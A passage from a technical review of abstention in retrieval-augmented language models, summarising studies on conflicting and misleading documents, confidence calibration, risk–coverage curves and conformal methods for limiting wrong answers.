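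Exact match doesn't favor precision either, because it gives zero both to a response that misses one valid answer and to a response that adds one false answer. If a system has the rest of the list right, it does best under this score by including any candidate that is more than 50% likely to be valid, which is the inclusion rule with *L* equal to *g* + *m*. A developer who sets *L* = 3, *m* = 0 and *g* = 1 would leave out a candidate with a 60% chance of being valid, but a system tuned for exact match would include it, making the system less cautious than that developer wants.

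The lower recall may come from agents conforming to the aggregator's list rather than from caution. Each agent sees this list after the first round. If 1956 is missing from it, the agent with the professor's document may withdraw that correct answer to match the list. The published precision and recall figures would be the same in either case.

A preference for precision also does little for a system that can't tell which answers are false. The documents for a RAMDocs question contain 2.20 valid answers on average and at most 0.61 false ones, so a candidate picked at random has about a 78% chance of being valid. With *g* = 1 and *m* = 0, a system that can't tell valid answers from false ones should list every candidate if *L* is below about 3.6, and none if *L* is higher. If the system read the documents perfectly, listing everything would give a precision of roughly 78%, about nine points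 higher than MADAM-RAG's, and would omit no valid answers. Much of the possible improvement on RAMDocs would therefore probably come from reading documents accurately.

Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) found similar evidence in a follow-up, *X-MADAM-RAG*. They built 300 Chinese and English test cases from RAMDocs, along with a simpler pipeline without debate. The pipeline extracts an answer from each document and groups matching answers by a fixed rule. It gives the answer if there is one group, lists the answers as conflicting if there are several, and abstains if there are none.

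With Qwen2.5 7B, the pipeline gave the reference answer in 96.7% of cases, against 87.0% for a plain prompt. But the documents used stock phrases such as "the answer is", and a simple pattern-matching program scored 100%. When Kang and colleagues reworded the documents and tested 100 cases, accuracy fell to 30% for the pipeline and 65% for the plain prompt. The rest of the pipeline scored 100% when they supplied each document's answer directly, so the errors came from the step that reads the documents.

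On the reworded documents, the pipeline gave answers that no document supported only 5% of the time, against 19% for the plain prompt, but it was right less than half as often. These rates count a false answer taken from a misinformation document as supported, so they measure how often each system invented answers, not how well it resisted misinformation. The study used one small model, and the reworded text was still artificial, but it illustrates why a low error rate is weak evidence of good judgement when recall or accuracy falls sharply.

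### Models that already leave out too much

More caution is a better idea for systems that mostly include too many answers than for those that already leave out too many. In *Consensus or Conflict?*, Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) found signs of systems leaving out too many. Their dataset, NATCONFQA, draws on real disagreements in two fact-checking collections, one about climate and one about health. Annotators took claims with both supporting and refuting evidence, turned them into questions, wrote out the answers and marked which ones contradict each other. The dataset has 269 questions with conflicting answers and 408 without, included for comparison. For a question about how fast Antarctica is losing ice, the sources put the yearly change at +82 and −220 gigatonnes, so a good response gives both figures and points out that they conflict.

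Eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, answered the questions with conflicts. The prompt asked for every distinct answer in one concise sentence. An automatic grader put their precision between 92.4% and 97.8%, but their recall only between 56.0% and 71.1%. Four of the models also answered the questions without conflicts:

| Model | Precision, no conflict | Recall, no conflict | Precision, conflict | Recall, conflict |
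|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.6 | 95.6 | 92.4 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 92.4 | 65.2 |
| o3 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 93.8 | 71.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.6 | 89.7 | 95.3 | 57.0 |

Conflict itself seems to make models leave answers out. The request for a single sentence can't explain the lower recall on questions with conflicts, because it applied to both sets of questions. Excluding yes/no questions, the questions without conflicts also had more answers to list, an average of 3.8 compared with 2.6 for those with conflicts.

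A human annotator reviewed 160 responses to the conflict questions and found errors in half of them. In 42% of the faulty responses, the model gave one answer and left out the rest. In 17% it merged the answers into a vaguer one, such as a range, and in 13% it invented an explanation to reconcile them. Only 5% failed to answer. One response to the Antarctica question gave only one figure, a gain of 82 gigatonnes of ice a year. It has perfect precision by the benchmark's measure, but leaves the reader unaware that another source reports a large loss.

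However, the high precision is not evidence that models reject false documents. Nachshoni and colleagues count an answer as correct if it appears anywhere in the passages, and they planted no misinformation, so models could score well by copying.

The gap between precision and recall is also uncertain. It almost disappeared when a person graded 120 responses from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 had 85.5% precision and 84.8% recall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 79.9% precision and 83.4% recall. The strongest models may therefore omit answers about as often as they give unsupported ones, not several times more often. The fall in recall between the two sets is harder to dismiss because the same automatic grader scored both.

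*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (2026) also reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall well short. The benchmark has 1,814 real questions, with an average of 9.58 web paragraphs per question. One of its three tasks measures how many of the answers a model covers.

Ordinary web searches probably resemble NATCONFQA more than RAMDocs, because Cattan and colleagues could rarely trace a conflict to misinformation. In such searches, generally telling a system to omit doubtful answers would mostly remove correct or genuinely disputed ones. The argument for precision is stronger when false documents are common, for example because someone is planting them, but only if the system can identify them.

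Some omissions don't improve precision. When Nachshoni and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling models to indicate which answers conflict, GPT-4o's recall rose from 59.3% to 66.0% and its precision rose from 92.4% to 94.6%. For o3, recall rose by 7.3 points and precision fell by 2.1. Recall improved for six of the eight models, but fell by 3.3 points for Qwen3-235B.

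## Why models answer when the evidence is misleading

A system can leave out a false answer only if something indicates that the answer may be wrong. Suppose a system is asked for Michael Jordan's birth year. The evidence is missing if no retrieved document contains an answer, as when every page discusses his shoe contracts. It is misleading if a document clearly supports a wrong answer, as when the only page with a birth year gives 1998. The system should abstain in both cases unless it has the correct answer in its own memory. In practice, models often detect missing evidence but not misleading evidence, because they mostly check whether the documents contain an answer, and a false document does contain one.

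### Checking whether the documents contain an answer

Most models can abstain for lack of evidence when told to. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models on 100 questions with no documents, where abstaining was always the right response. Without an instruction to abstain, all three models answered every question. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62.

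Missing evidence is harder to spot when there are documents on the right topic. Joren, Zhang and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Sufficient Context* (2024). Documents are sufficient if they give enough information to support a plausible answer, meaning one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a live system can use it. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied it to 115 deliberately difficult examples and matched the human labels on 93% of them.

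The definition deliberately allows the documents to contain a wrong answer, but it counts contradictory documents as insufficient. If one page gave 1963 for the basketball player and another gave 1998, the two together would fail the test, though the 1998 page would pass on its own. The test can therefore detect a false document only when a true one contradicts it.

Abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient would also lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of the time still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, often because they had learned the answer in training or could fill gaps in the documents. But the models abstained less when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the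 documents often had the answer. However, the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient, perhaps because having any documents made them more confident.

A stricter check is whether the answer came from the documents. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing the people, places and organisations in the question and documents with invented ones, shifting the dates, and asking the model again. The method then translates the new answer back into the original names. It does this three times and keeps the original answer only if at least two of the three translated answers match it. A model that relied only on an association with a famous name should stop giving the same answer once the name is replaced.

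One question was what position Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage mentioned only that he had spent much of his career as a winger, and the model answered "winger". When his name was replaced with invented names such as Elian Voss, the model answered "winger" in only one of three versions, so the system abstained.

On 200 hard questions that the documents couldn't answer, Twin Worlds abstained 71% of the time and the sufficient-context test 11%. This comparison is biased toward Twin Worlds because Nguyen and colleagues chose questions that the sufficient-context test had already got wrong. On 2,000 other unanswerable questions, the two methods abstained about equally often with GPT-5.1 (70.1% and 70.7%). Twin Worlds had a clearer advantage on MIRAGE, a set of answerable questions, where it abstained on 0.5% and the sufficient-context test on 49.6%.

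Twin Worlds would probably not catch a misleading document, and the experiments included no documents designed to support a wrong answer. Suppose the only relevant page gives 1998 as Michael Jordan's birth year. With a new name and a shifted date, the model would still copy the year from the page, and reversing the shift would give 1998 each time. The false answer would pass because it comes from the document. Changing the name to Elian Voss also makes the error harder to notice, because the model can no longer check the page against what it may know about Jordan.

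### The same questions with missing and misleading evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured the difference between the two cases directly. The benchmark, GRAB-RAG, has 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require combining facts from two passages. Each question comes with five passages, in up to four versions:

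- **Good evidence:** all five passages come from the set that supports the correct answer, with repeats where there are too few.
- **Degraded evidence:** three passages come from that set, and two are on topic but lack the answer.
- **Missing evidence:** all five are on topic but lack the answer.
- **Misleading evidence:** one altered passage supports a wrong answer, and the other four lack any answer.

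A program made each altered passage by replacing the correct answer with something of the same type. In a passage about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", for example, it replaced Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. The program succeeded for 532 of the 1,000 questions. Setiawan checked 200 of the swaps by hand and judged 13% of them broken, including one that replaced Indonesia's opponent in a war with the Samuel Adams Brewery. The models answered slightly more often when the broken swaps were excluded, so those swaps don't explain the results.

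Three small open models, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were each tested under five policies. The first was an instruction to answer from the passages, with no mention of abstaining. The second added an instruction to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, and the third added an instruction to reason step by step first about whether they had enough.

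The fourth and fifth policies also used the model's parametric memory. Both started with the second policy's answer and then asked the model the same question without any passages. If the model answered from memory with a stated confidence of at least 50 out of 100, the fourth policy abstained when the two answers differed. The fifth abstained when a separate model found a passage that contradicted the answer from memory.

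| Policy | Answered, misleading evidence | Answered, good evidence | Over-abstention, good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if information is lacking | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0.0% |
| Reason first, then decide | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare with memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Look for contradictions with memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

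Over-abstention means declining questions that the system would have answered correctly. Here it is the share of questions a policy declines among those the second policy answered correctly, so the second policy scores zero.

With the plain instruction to abstain, the models answered at most 3% of questions with missing evidence but an average of 41.6% of those with misleading evidence. The rate for misleading evidence ranged from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. About 63% of the answers based on misleading evidence repeated the planted falsehood, and only 3% were correct.

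In a sense, the models were following instructions. The prompt told them to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, and the altered passage had plenty. This also explains why step-by-step reasoning helped so little, since the models were still reasoning about whether the passages had enough information.

Averaged over all policies, the models abstained on 81.7% of the misleading questions in HotpotQA, compared with 52.4% in Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that changing a name in one HotpotQA passage often breaks its link to another, which makes the passages detectably inconsistent. If so, the models were detecting inconsistency rather than falsehood, and they would still answer from false documents that were consistent with each other.

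### What a check against memory costs

Comparing answers with memory cut the answer rate on misleading evidence from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also cut the rate on good evidence from 79.3% to 33.4%. These are reductions of 68% and 58%, so the method was only a little better than withholding answers at random.

Without passages, these models correctly answered just 12.0% of the questions used in the misleading condition. Yet when they answered from memory, their average stated confidence was 91.4 out of 100. A wrong answer from memory conflicts with a true passage as readily as with a false one, so the check rejected both.

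A further experiment on Llama and Natural Questions supports this explanation. Setiawan replaced the model's memory with the correct answer in the contradiction check. Over-abstention on good evidence fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the answer rate on misleading evidence stayed about the same (7.4% and 6.9%). No live system has the correct answer available, but a model with a better memory should over-abstain much less on good evidence when it uses the check. Over-abstention on degraded evidence was still 58.3% even when the check used the correct answer.

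Whether the memory comparison is worthwhile depends on how common misleading evidence is. Let *q* be the share of questions with misleading evidence, and suppose the rest have good evidence. To begin with, assume that all answers based on good evidence are right and all those based on misleading evidence are wrong. The check then prevents 0.283 wrong answers per misleading question (41.6% minus 13.3%) and loses 0.459 right answers per good one (79.3% minus 33.4%). With an error penalty of *L*, it pays when

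0.283 × *L* × *q* > 0.459 × (1 − *q*), which rearranges to *q* > 0.459/(0.459 + 0.283*L*).

For *L* = 3, misleading evidence must affect more than 35% of questions. The threshold is 62% for *L* = 1 and 15% for *L* = 9. The contradiction check loses fewer right answers, so for *L* = 3 it is worthwhile once misleading evidence affects about 23% of questions.

The rate of misleading evidence in ordinary web search is probably well below 35%, since misinformation caused a conflict in only about 1% of Cattan and colleagues' queries. Outdated pages can also mislead a system, so the true rate is higher than 1%, but the memory comparison makes more sense where someone is planting false documents.

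The 35% figure is too high if some of the answers withheld on good evidence were wrong. If 90% of these answers were right, each would be worth 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points on average instead of 1, and the break-even point would fall to 24%. At 75%, the correctness threshold for *L* = 3, the answers would be worth zero points on average, and the break-even point would also fall to zero.

Setiawan's scoring suggests that these models may be below that threshold. Without an instruction to abstain, only 56.9% of their answers on good evidence exactly matched a reference answer. If the withheld answers were no better than this, the check would improve the score even with no misleading evidence, but never answering would score higher still. But exact match is a strict measure. Of the 205 answers that it marked wrong and that models withheld when told to abstain, 134 shared at least one word with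 the reference. The break-even point for *L* = 3 is therefore between 0 and 35%, and finding it would require a fairer count of the right answers.

### Confidence when the only document is wrong

A confidence threshold filters out false answers only if the model's confidence falls when the evidence is bad. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested whether this happens using HealthContradict, a set of 920 yes/no health questions, each paired with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered every question under five conditions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no".

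| Documents supplied | Accuracy | Calibration error | Confidence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 | 0.665 |
| Correct one only | 91.6% | 0.057 | 0.813 |
| Wrong one only | 42.5% | 0.456 | 0.477 |
| Both, correct one first | 82.5% | 0.084 | 0.754 |
| Both, wrong one first | 71.4% | 0.168 | 0.654 |

Calibration measures how closely confidence matches how often answers are correct, and the calibration error is the average gap between the two. The last column gives the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling them apart.

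When given only the wrong document, the models correctly answered fewer than half of the questions, though they got most of them right with no documents. The calibration error was eight times as high as with only the correct document, and the models' confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Abstaining on the least confident answers therefore didn't help, and accuracy was one or two percentage points lower when the models answered only their most confident 75%, 50% or 25% of questions than when they answered everything.

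The models answered partly because they were following their prompts, which instructed them to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge". A model that does this faithfully will give a wrong answer with high confidence when the document is wrong. A prompt that let the models disagree with the document might have produced better answers and more useful confidence scores.

Supplying both documents didn't help on average either. With the correct one first, accuracy was about the same as with no documents, and with the wrong one first it was 11 points lower. Reversing the order changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes with one order and no with the other, at nearly 100% confidence both times. The newest model tested, Qwen3.5-9B, was the least affected. Its accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between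 orders, which could be chance.

A system can use this weakness to decide when to abstain, by asking the question twice with the documents in both orders and answering only if the answer stays the same. Han and colleagues didn't try this, but their averages allow a rough estimate of the effect. About 81% of answers stayed the same, and about 83% of those were right, compared with 77% when every question is answered with the documents in a random order. With *L* = 3, abstaining when the answer changes would raise the average score from about 0.08 to 0.26 points per question, but it requires a second model call. It can't help when the false document is the only one, because there is nothing to reorder.

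### A score that predicts confident mistakes

Han and colleagues instead trained a detector to predict when a model is confidently wrong. It is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that takes the answer's confidence and related measures along with numerical representations of the question and documents. During training, it learned to recognise wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7. The conflict-aware score combines its prediction with the confidence itself:

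*s* = (1 − *α*) × *c* − *α* × *r*

Here *c* is the confidence, *r* is the detector's estimate of the probability that the answer is confidently wrong, and *α* sets the weight on each. The main experiments used *α* = 0.5. An answer with *c* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.8 scores 0.075, while one with *c* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.1 scores 0.35, so the system would rank the second answer higher despite its lower confidence.

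The table shows how much the score improved selective accuracy compared with confidence alone in the two hardest conditions, when the system aimed to answer 75%, 50% or 25% of questions. The final accuracies are in brackets.

| Documents supplied | 75% coverage | 50% coverage | 25% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong one only | +7.2 points (47.2%) | +20.4 points (60.8%) | +33.4 points (72.6%) |
| Both, wrong one first | +3.6 points (79.6%) | +10.4 points (88.0%) | +14.4 points (94.1%) |

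These gains are large, but they don't make answering worthwhile at *L* = 3 when models see only the wrong document. At 25% coverage, accuracy was 72.6%, just under the 75% threshold, so each answer would lose about 0.1 points on average. The comparison at that level is also uneven. With only the wrong document, actual coverage was 22% for the conflict-aware score but 39% for the confidence baseline, apparently because some models gave many answers almost identical confidence. This may have inflated the gain with both documents, where confidence is somewhat informative.

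A bigger problem is that Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each condition. They trained the wrong-document detector only on examples in which the document was wrong, so it may have learned to treat agreement with the document as a sign of error. In a live system, the same rule would reject answers based on true documents. Choosing the right detector would require information about whether the document is false, and a system with that information wouldn't need a detector.

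The method seems fragile, because a second version of the detector did much worse with the same inputs. This version learned to predict whether the model's confidence was much lower than it had been with only the correct document, while the original learned from answers marked right or wrong. On a ranking scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, the original scored 0.718 with only the wrong document, and the second version scored 0.460. With both documents and the wrong one first, the scores were 0.725 and 0.581. The model's confidence alone beat the second version in both conditions. A fairer test of practical use would train one detector on a realistic mix of good, bad and conflicting documents.

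### Which side models take when documents disagree

A true document among the false ones should make abstention easier, but only if the system detects that the documents disagree. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024) found in *ECON* that GPT-4 detected only 65.6% of the conflicts between pairs of short texts, although 91.8% of the conflicts it reported were real. Detecting a conflict didn't guarantee a sensible response either. Claude 3 Sonnet favored one text without giving a reason in 23.7% of cases, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku did so in 38.1%. These models are old, and they abstained more often when the conflict was stronger.

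When a model chooses between conflicting claims, the source of each claim matters. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The two tables differed in one detail, such as a birth date, and each named an invented source. Since the models couldn't know the right answer, any shift in their choices had to come from the named source. Most models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users.

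That ranking is a reasonable default, but repetition overturned it. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's. Two tables from two different users had a similar effect. But when Schuster and colleagues named both users above a single table, the models mostly still preferred the government's. So the models responded to the repeated text much more than to the number of people making the claim. A retriever that returns several copies of one false article could therefore push a model towards it. Warning the models in the prompt not to be swayed by repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

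The models rarely abstained when given the option. When the researchers added the answer "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, even when no sources were named and nothing favoured one value over the other. The careful response in that case was to abstain or report both values. Some of the larger models gave the option a higher probability, up to 59.4% for Qwen2.5 32B, but model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since OLMo-2 32B gave it only 0.2%.

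### Tests on larger commercial models

GRAB-RAG and the health study cover only small open models, which have less factual knowledge than the models behind the main commercial chatbots. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lai and Huang wrote three passages for each of 3,629 questions about news events: one true, one false, and one without the answer. About half the events happened before the models' training data ended, so the data could have included them. The rest happened afterwards.

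The study compared two main prompts. The first let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and told it to give whichever answer it believed if the two conflicted. The second told it to check that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, treat it as the main basis for the answer, and abstain if it failed the check. The second prompt did worse on the earlier events, even though it sounds more careful.

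| Model | False answers accepted, own judgement | False answers accepted, checking prompt | Correct on true passages, own judgement | Correct on true passages, checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

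The checking prompt made every model accept more false answers and give fewer correct ones. When the passage was true, GPT-5.1 abstained on nearly all the questions it no longer answered correctly. On 186 questions that it had answered correctly with both the true and the false passage under the first prompt, it now abstained when given the true passage and repeated the falsehood when given the false one.

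The instruction to prefer the passage, rather than the request to check it, seems to be the main cause of the false answers. On 902 of the later events, telling models to prefer the passage without checking it raised the share of false answers in all five models tested this way. Switching from that prompt to the checking prompt lowered the share again. The prompts also differed in other wording, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause.

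A third prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. On the earlier events, it restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had replaced with the planted falsehood under the checking prompt. Accuracy on true passages stayed within a point of its original level for every model. This is a much better trade-off than the memory check in GRAB-RAG, probably because these models have more stored knowledge and can compare the passage with it.

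The improvement depends on the model having some information about the event. When allowed to use its own judgement, GPT-5.1 accepted 42.7% of false answers about earlier events but 92.0% about later ones. With the warning in the prompt, o4-mini still accepted 75.2% of the false answers about the 902 later events, down from 82.3%. Newer models will have information about more of these events, but some events will always be too recent, and recent news is one of the main reasons to use retrieval.

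Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested only on the later half of the test, where memory couldn't help. The checking prompt lowered its share of false answers from 71.6% to 60.9%, almost entirely because the model abstained more often, but also lowered its accuracy on true passages from 71.6% to 56.0%. By the same calculation as for GRAB-RAG, with *L* = 3, the prompt is worthwhile only if at least about a third of the passages are false. However, each question came with a single passage and no named source, so the model couldn't compare documents or judge the publisher.

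## Setting an answer threshold outside the model

A prompt leaves the decision to abstain with the model. A developer can instead have the model propose an answer every time, and use separate software to show it only if a confidence score is high enough. Wen and colleagues describe this as the typical approach to abstention. Its main practical advantage is that the developer can make the system more or less cautious by changing one number. The procedure has four steps:

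1. Get a confidence score for each proposed answer.
2. Recalibrate the scores on questions with known answers, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right.
3. Choose a threshold.
4. Show the answers that reach it and abstain on the rest.

If the scores are well calibrated, Chow's rule gives the threshold as *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). If they aren't, the developer has to find one by testing different values on labelled questions.

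### Where the confidence score comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability. Multiplying these probabilities produces a score at almost no extra cost, but long answers score lower simply because they are long. A model can also be certain of each token and still unsure of the answer. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen 0.5B, a very small model, on a multiple-choice question whose answer was B. Its token probabilities showed complete certainty in D, but five repeated attempts gave D, A, B, D and C. (The repeated attempts presumably used more random settings, or nearly all of them would have been D.)

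One common confidence score is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. Exact matching fails when the wording varies, so some methods ask a model whether two answers mean the same thing. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how spread out they are across the groups. All of these methods require several model calls per question.

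Asking the model to rate its own confidence takes fewer resources but is cruder. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability for flagging unsafe text. With at most 1% of safe text wrongly flagged, QwQ-32B caught 30.6% of the unsafe text using token probabilities and 10.0% using stated confidence. Models tend to state only a few different values, which makes it hard to set a threshold precisely. That problem probably affects question answering too.

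A verifier is a separate model, which can be very small, that checks whether the documents support the answer. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only to judge whether one text implies another matched or outperformed language models' confidence ratings, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But like the sufficient-context test, a verifier will approve a false answer that a document supports.

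### Recalibrating the scores

Suppose 200 labelled answers scored about 0.9 and only 140 of them were right. The developer can treat a score of 0.9 as a 70% chance of being right, and convert other scores the same way. This makes the comparison with *t* meaningful, but it usually doesn't change the ranking of answers, so a false answer that scored higher than a true one will usually still do so.

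Scores from a model without documents also need recalibrating once retrieval is added. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) sampled ten answers per question and estimated how many different meanings they had. On one dataset, Mistral 7B's answers became more consistent when it was given a document, even an irrelevant one. The average number of meanings fell from 4.18 without documents to 1.08, both with a document that contained the answer and with an irrelevant one.

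Soudani and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each uncertainty score by a factor that depends mainly on whether the documents support the answer. They set the factor's weights using 300 labelled questions per dataset. Because the factor differs between questions, it can change how answers rank by uncertainty. When they applied it to semantic entropy for Llama 2 on the same dataset, the probability that a right answer had lower uncertainty than a wrong one rose from about 64% to 72%.

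However, they assume that the documents are correct and don't contradict each other. The best-performing version gave support for the answer a weight of 0.90, and agreement with the model's answer from memory a weight of only 0.05. If a document were false, the correction would therefore mostly raise confidence in the false answer.

### The risk–coverage curve

The table shows ten invented questions in order of confidence. Each row gives the result of setting the threshold at that row's confidence, so that the system shows that row's answer and all those above it. Risk is the share of shown answers that are wrong, or one minus selective accuracy.

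| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.96 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.93 | Right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.85 | Right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.80 | Right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.70 | Right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.50 | Right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.30 | Wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

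Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. In this example, risk stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25% at 40% coverage, falls to 14% at 70%, and rises to 30% at full coverage. A perfect confidence score would rank the three wrong answers last, so risk would stay at zero up to 70% coverage. With random scores, the curve would be flat at about 30% on average. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, but a system in use operates at only one point on the curve.

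The best threshold depends on the error penalty, *L*. The system scores highest by showing nine answers if *L* is below 1, seven if it is between 1 and 3, and only the top three if it is above 3. The number drops from seven to three because a threshold high enough to remove the confident mistake at 0.90 also removes the three right answers just below it. A false document can easily produce a mistake like this.

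### Conformal abstention

Ten questions are far too few to trust the curve, since the next ten might look quite different. Conformal methods choose the threshold with an allowance for the size of the sample. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied one to whole answers. The developer collects *n* calibration questions with known answers and picks a maximum error rate, α. The threshold is then the lowest one at which

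(*W* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *W* is the number of wrong answers shown on the calibration questions. The added 1 in effect counts the next question as an error. With the ten questions above and α = 0.2, *W* can be at most 1, so the system shows seven answers. With α = 0.1 it can't show any wrong answer and stops at three. If α is below 1/11, it has to abstain on everything.

The guarantee is that the probability of showing a wrong answer to the next question is at most α, averaged over random draws of both the calibration questions and the next question. It requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that the next question could just as well have been one of the calibration questions.

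This guarantee limits wrong answers to a share α of all questions, including those the system declines, so a system with α = 0.1 that answers 20% of questions could be wrong in half of its answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' proof needs a measure that never rises when the threshold does. The number of wrong answers has this property, but risk doesn't, as the table shows.

The guarantee also applies only to the overall error rate, so the rate for a particular kind of question can be much higher. Suppose a system gives wrong answers to 2% of questions with consistent sources and 30% of questions with conflicting sources. If one question in ten has conflicting sources, the overall rate is 4.8%, and the system meets a 5% limit.

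Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Gemini Pro. On reasoning questions that often had long answers, with α = 0.1 and 3,200 calibration questions, the system abstained about 11% of the time when the score came from agreement among samples and 22% when it came from token probabilities. Both versions stayed under the limit. On short trivia answers, the two kinds of score did about equally well.

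### Limiting errors among the answers shown

More recent methods control risk itself, which is closer to what a reader wants to know. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate among the calibration answers that pass each possible threshold, calculates an upper bound on the true rate, and picks the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes another method, COIN, with the same kind of guarantee. This guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, over draws of the calibration set, not just on average.

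Setting the threshold takes more data than the table provides. Its top three answers contain no errors, but that only rules out a true error rate above 63% with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% would take at least 59 answers without an error.

Setting a threshold also requires a score that separates right answers from wrong ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that a score for whether a question is answerable mostly doesn't do this. With that score alone, the upper bound on wrong answers was at least 31% for every model tested. The paper therefore sets one threshold for answerability and another for confidence, and shows an answer only if it passes both. It certifies the error rates on labelled questions that weren't used to choose the thresholds. A false document can make a question look answerable, so protection against misinformation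 depends mostly on the confidence score.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers guarantees for both how often the model answers and how often it is right. The paper reports that 75% of the answers given were correct. This improves selective answering, but at *L* = 3 it only breaks even with never answering.

### Removing single claims from a long answer

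Declining a whole biography because one date is doubtful wastes everything else in it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove only the doubtful claims. Their method, conformal factuality, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a response and splits it into separate claims.
2. GPT-4 writes five more responses to the same question. Each claim's score is the number of these that also contain it.
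3. People label the claims in *n* calibration responses as supported or unsupported. For each response, the developer finds the lowest threshold at which, there and at every higher setting, all the remaining claims are supported.
4. The developer sorts these *n* thresholds from low to high and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With *n* = 50 and α = 0.2, that is the 41st.
5. For a new question, the system deletes every claim that scores below this threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a text.

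The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every claim left in the response is supported. As with conformal abstention, this probability is an average over calibration sets and over questions like those in the calibration set. The guarantee holds for any scoring method, even random scores, but with bad scores the method has to delete far more claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 responses in each of three datasets. For biographies, removing roughly half the claims raised the share of responses with no unsupported claim from under a third to about 80%. For ordinary search questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised that share by around 15 percentage points.

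One of their examples shows how this can hide an ambiguity. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name: a blues musician, a politician, an American football player and a screenwriter. The filtered response described only the musician. The original list did contain falsehoods, but readers of the short version can't tell that the name is shared. Scoring by repetition will tend to remove less famous namesakes because they appear in fewer of the extra responses, whether or not the facts about them are right.

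### How much the filter deletes

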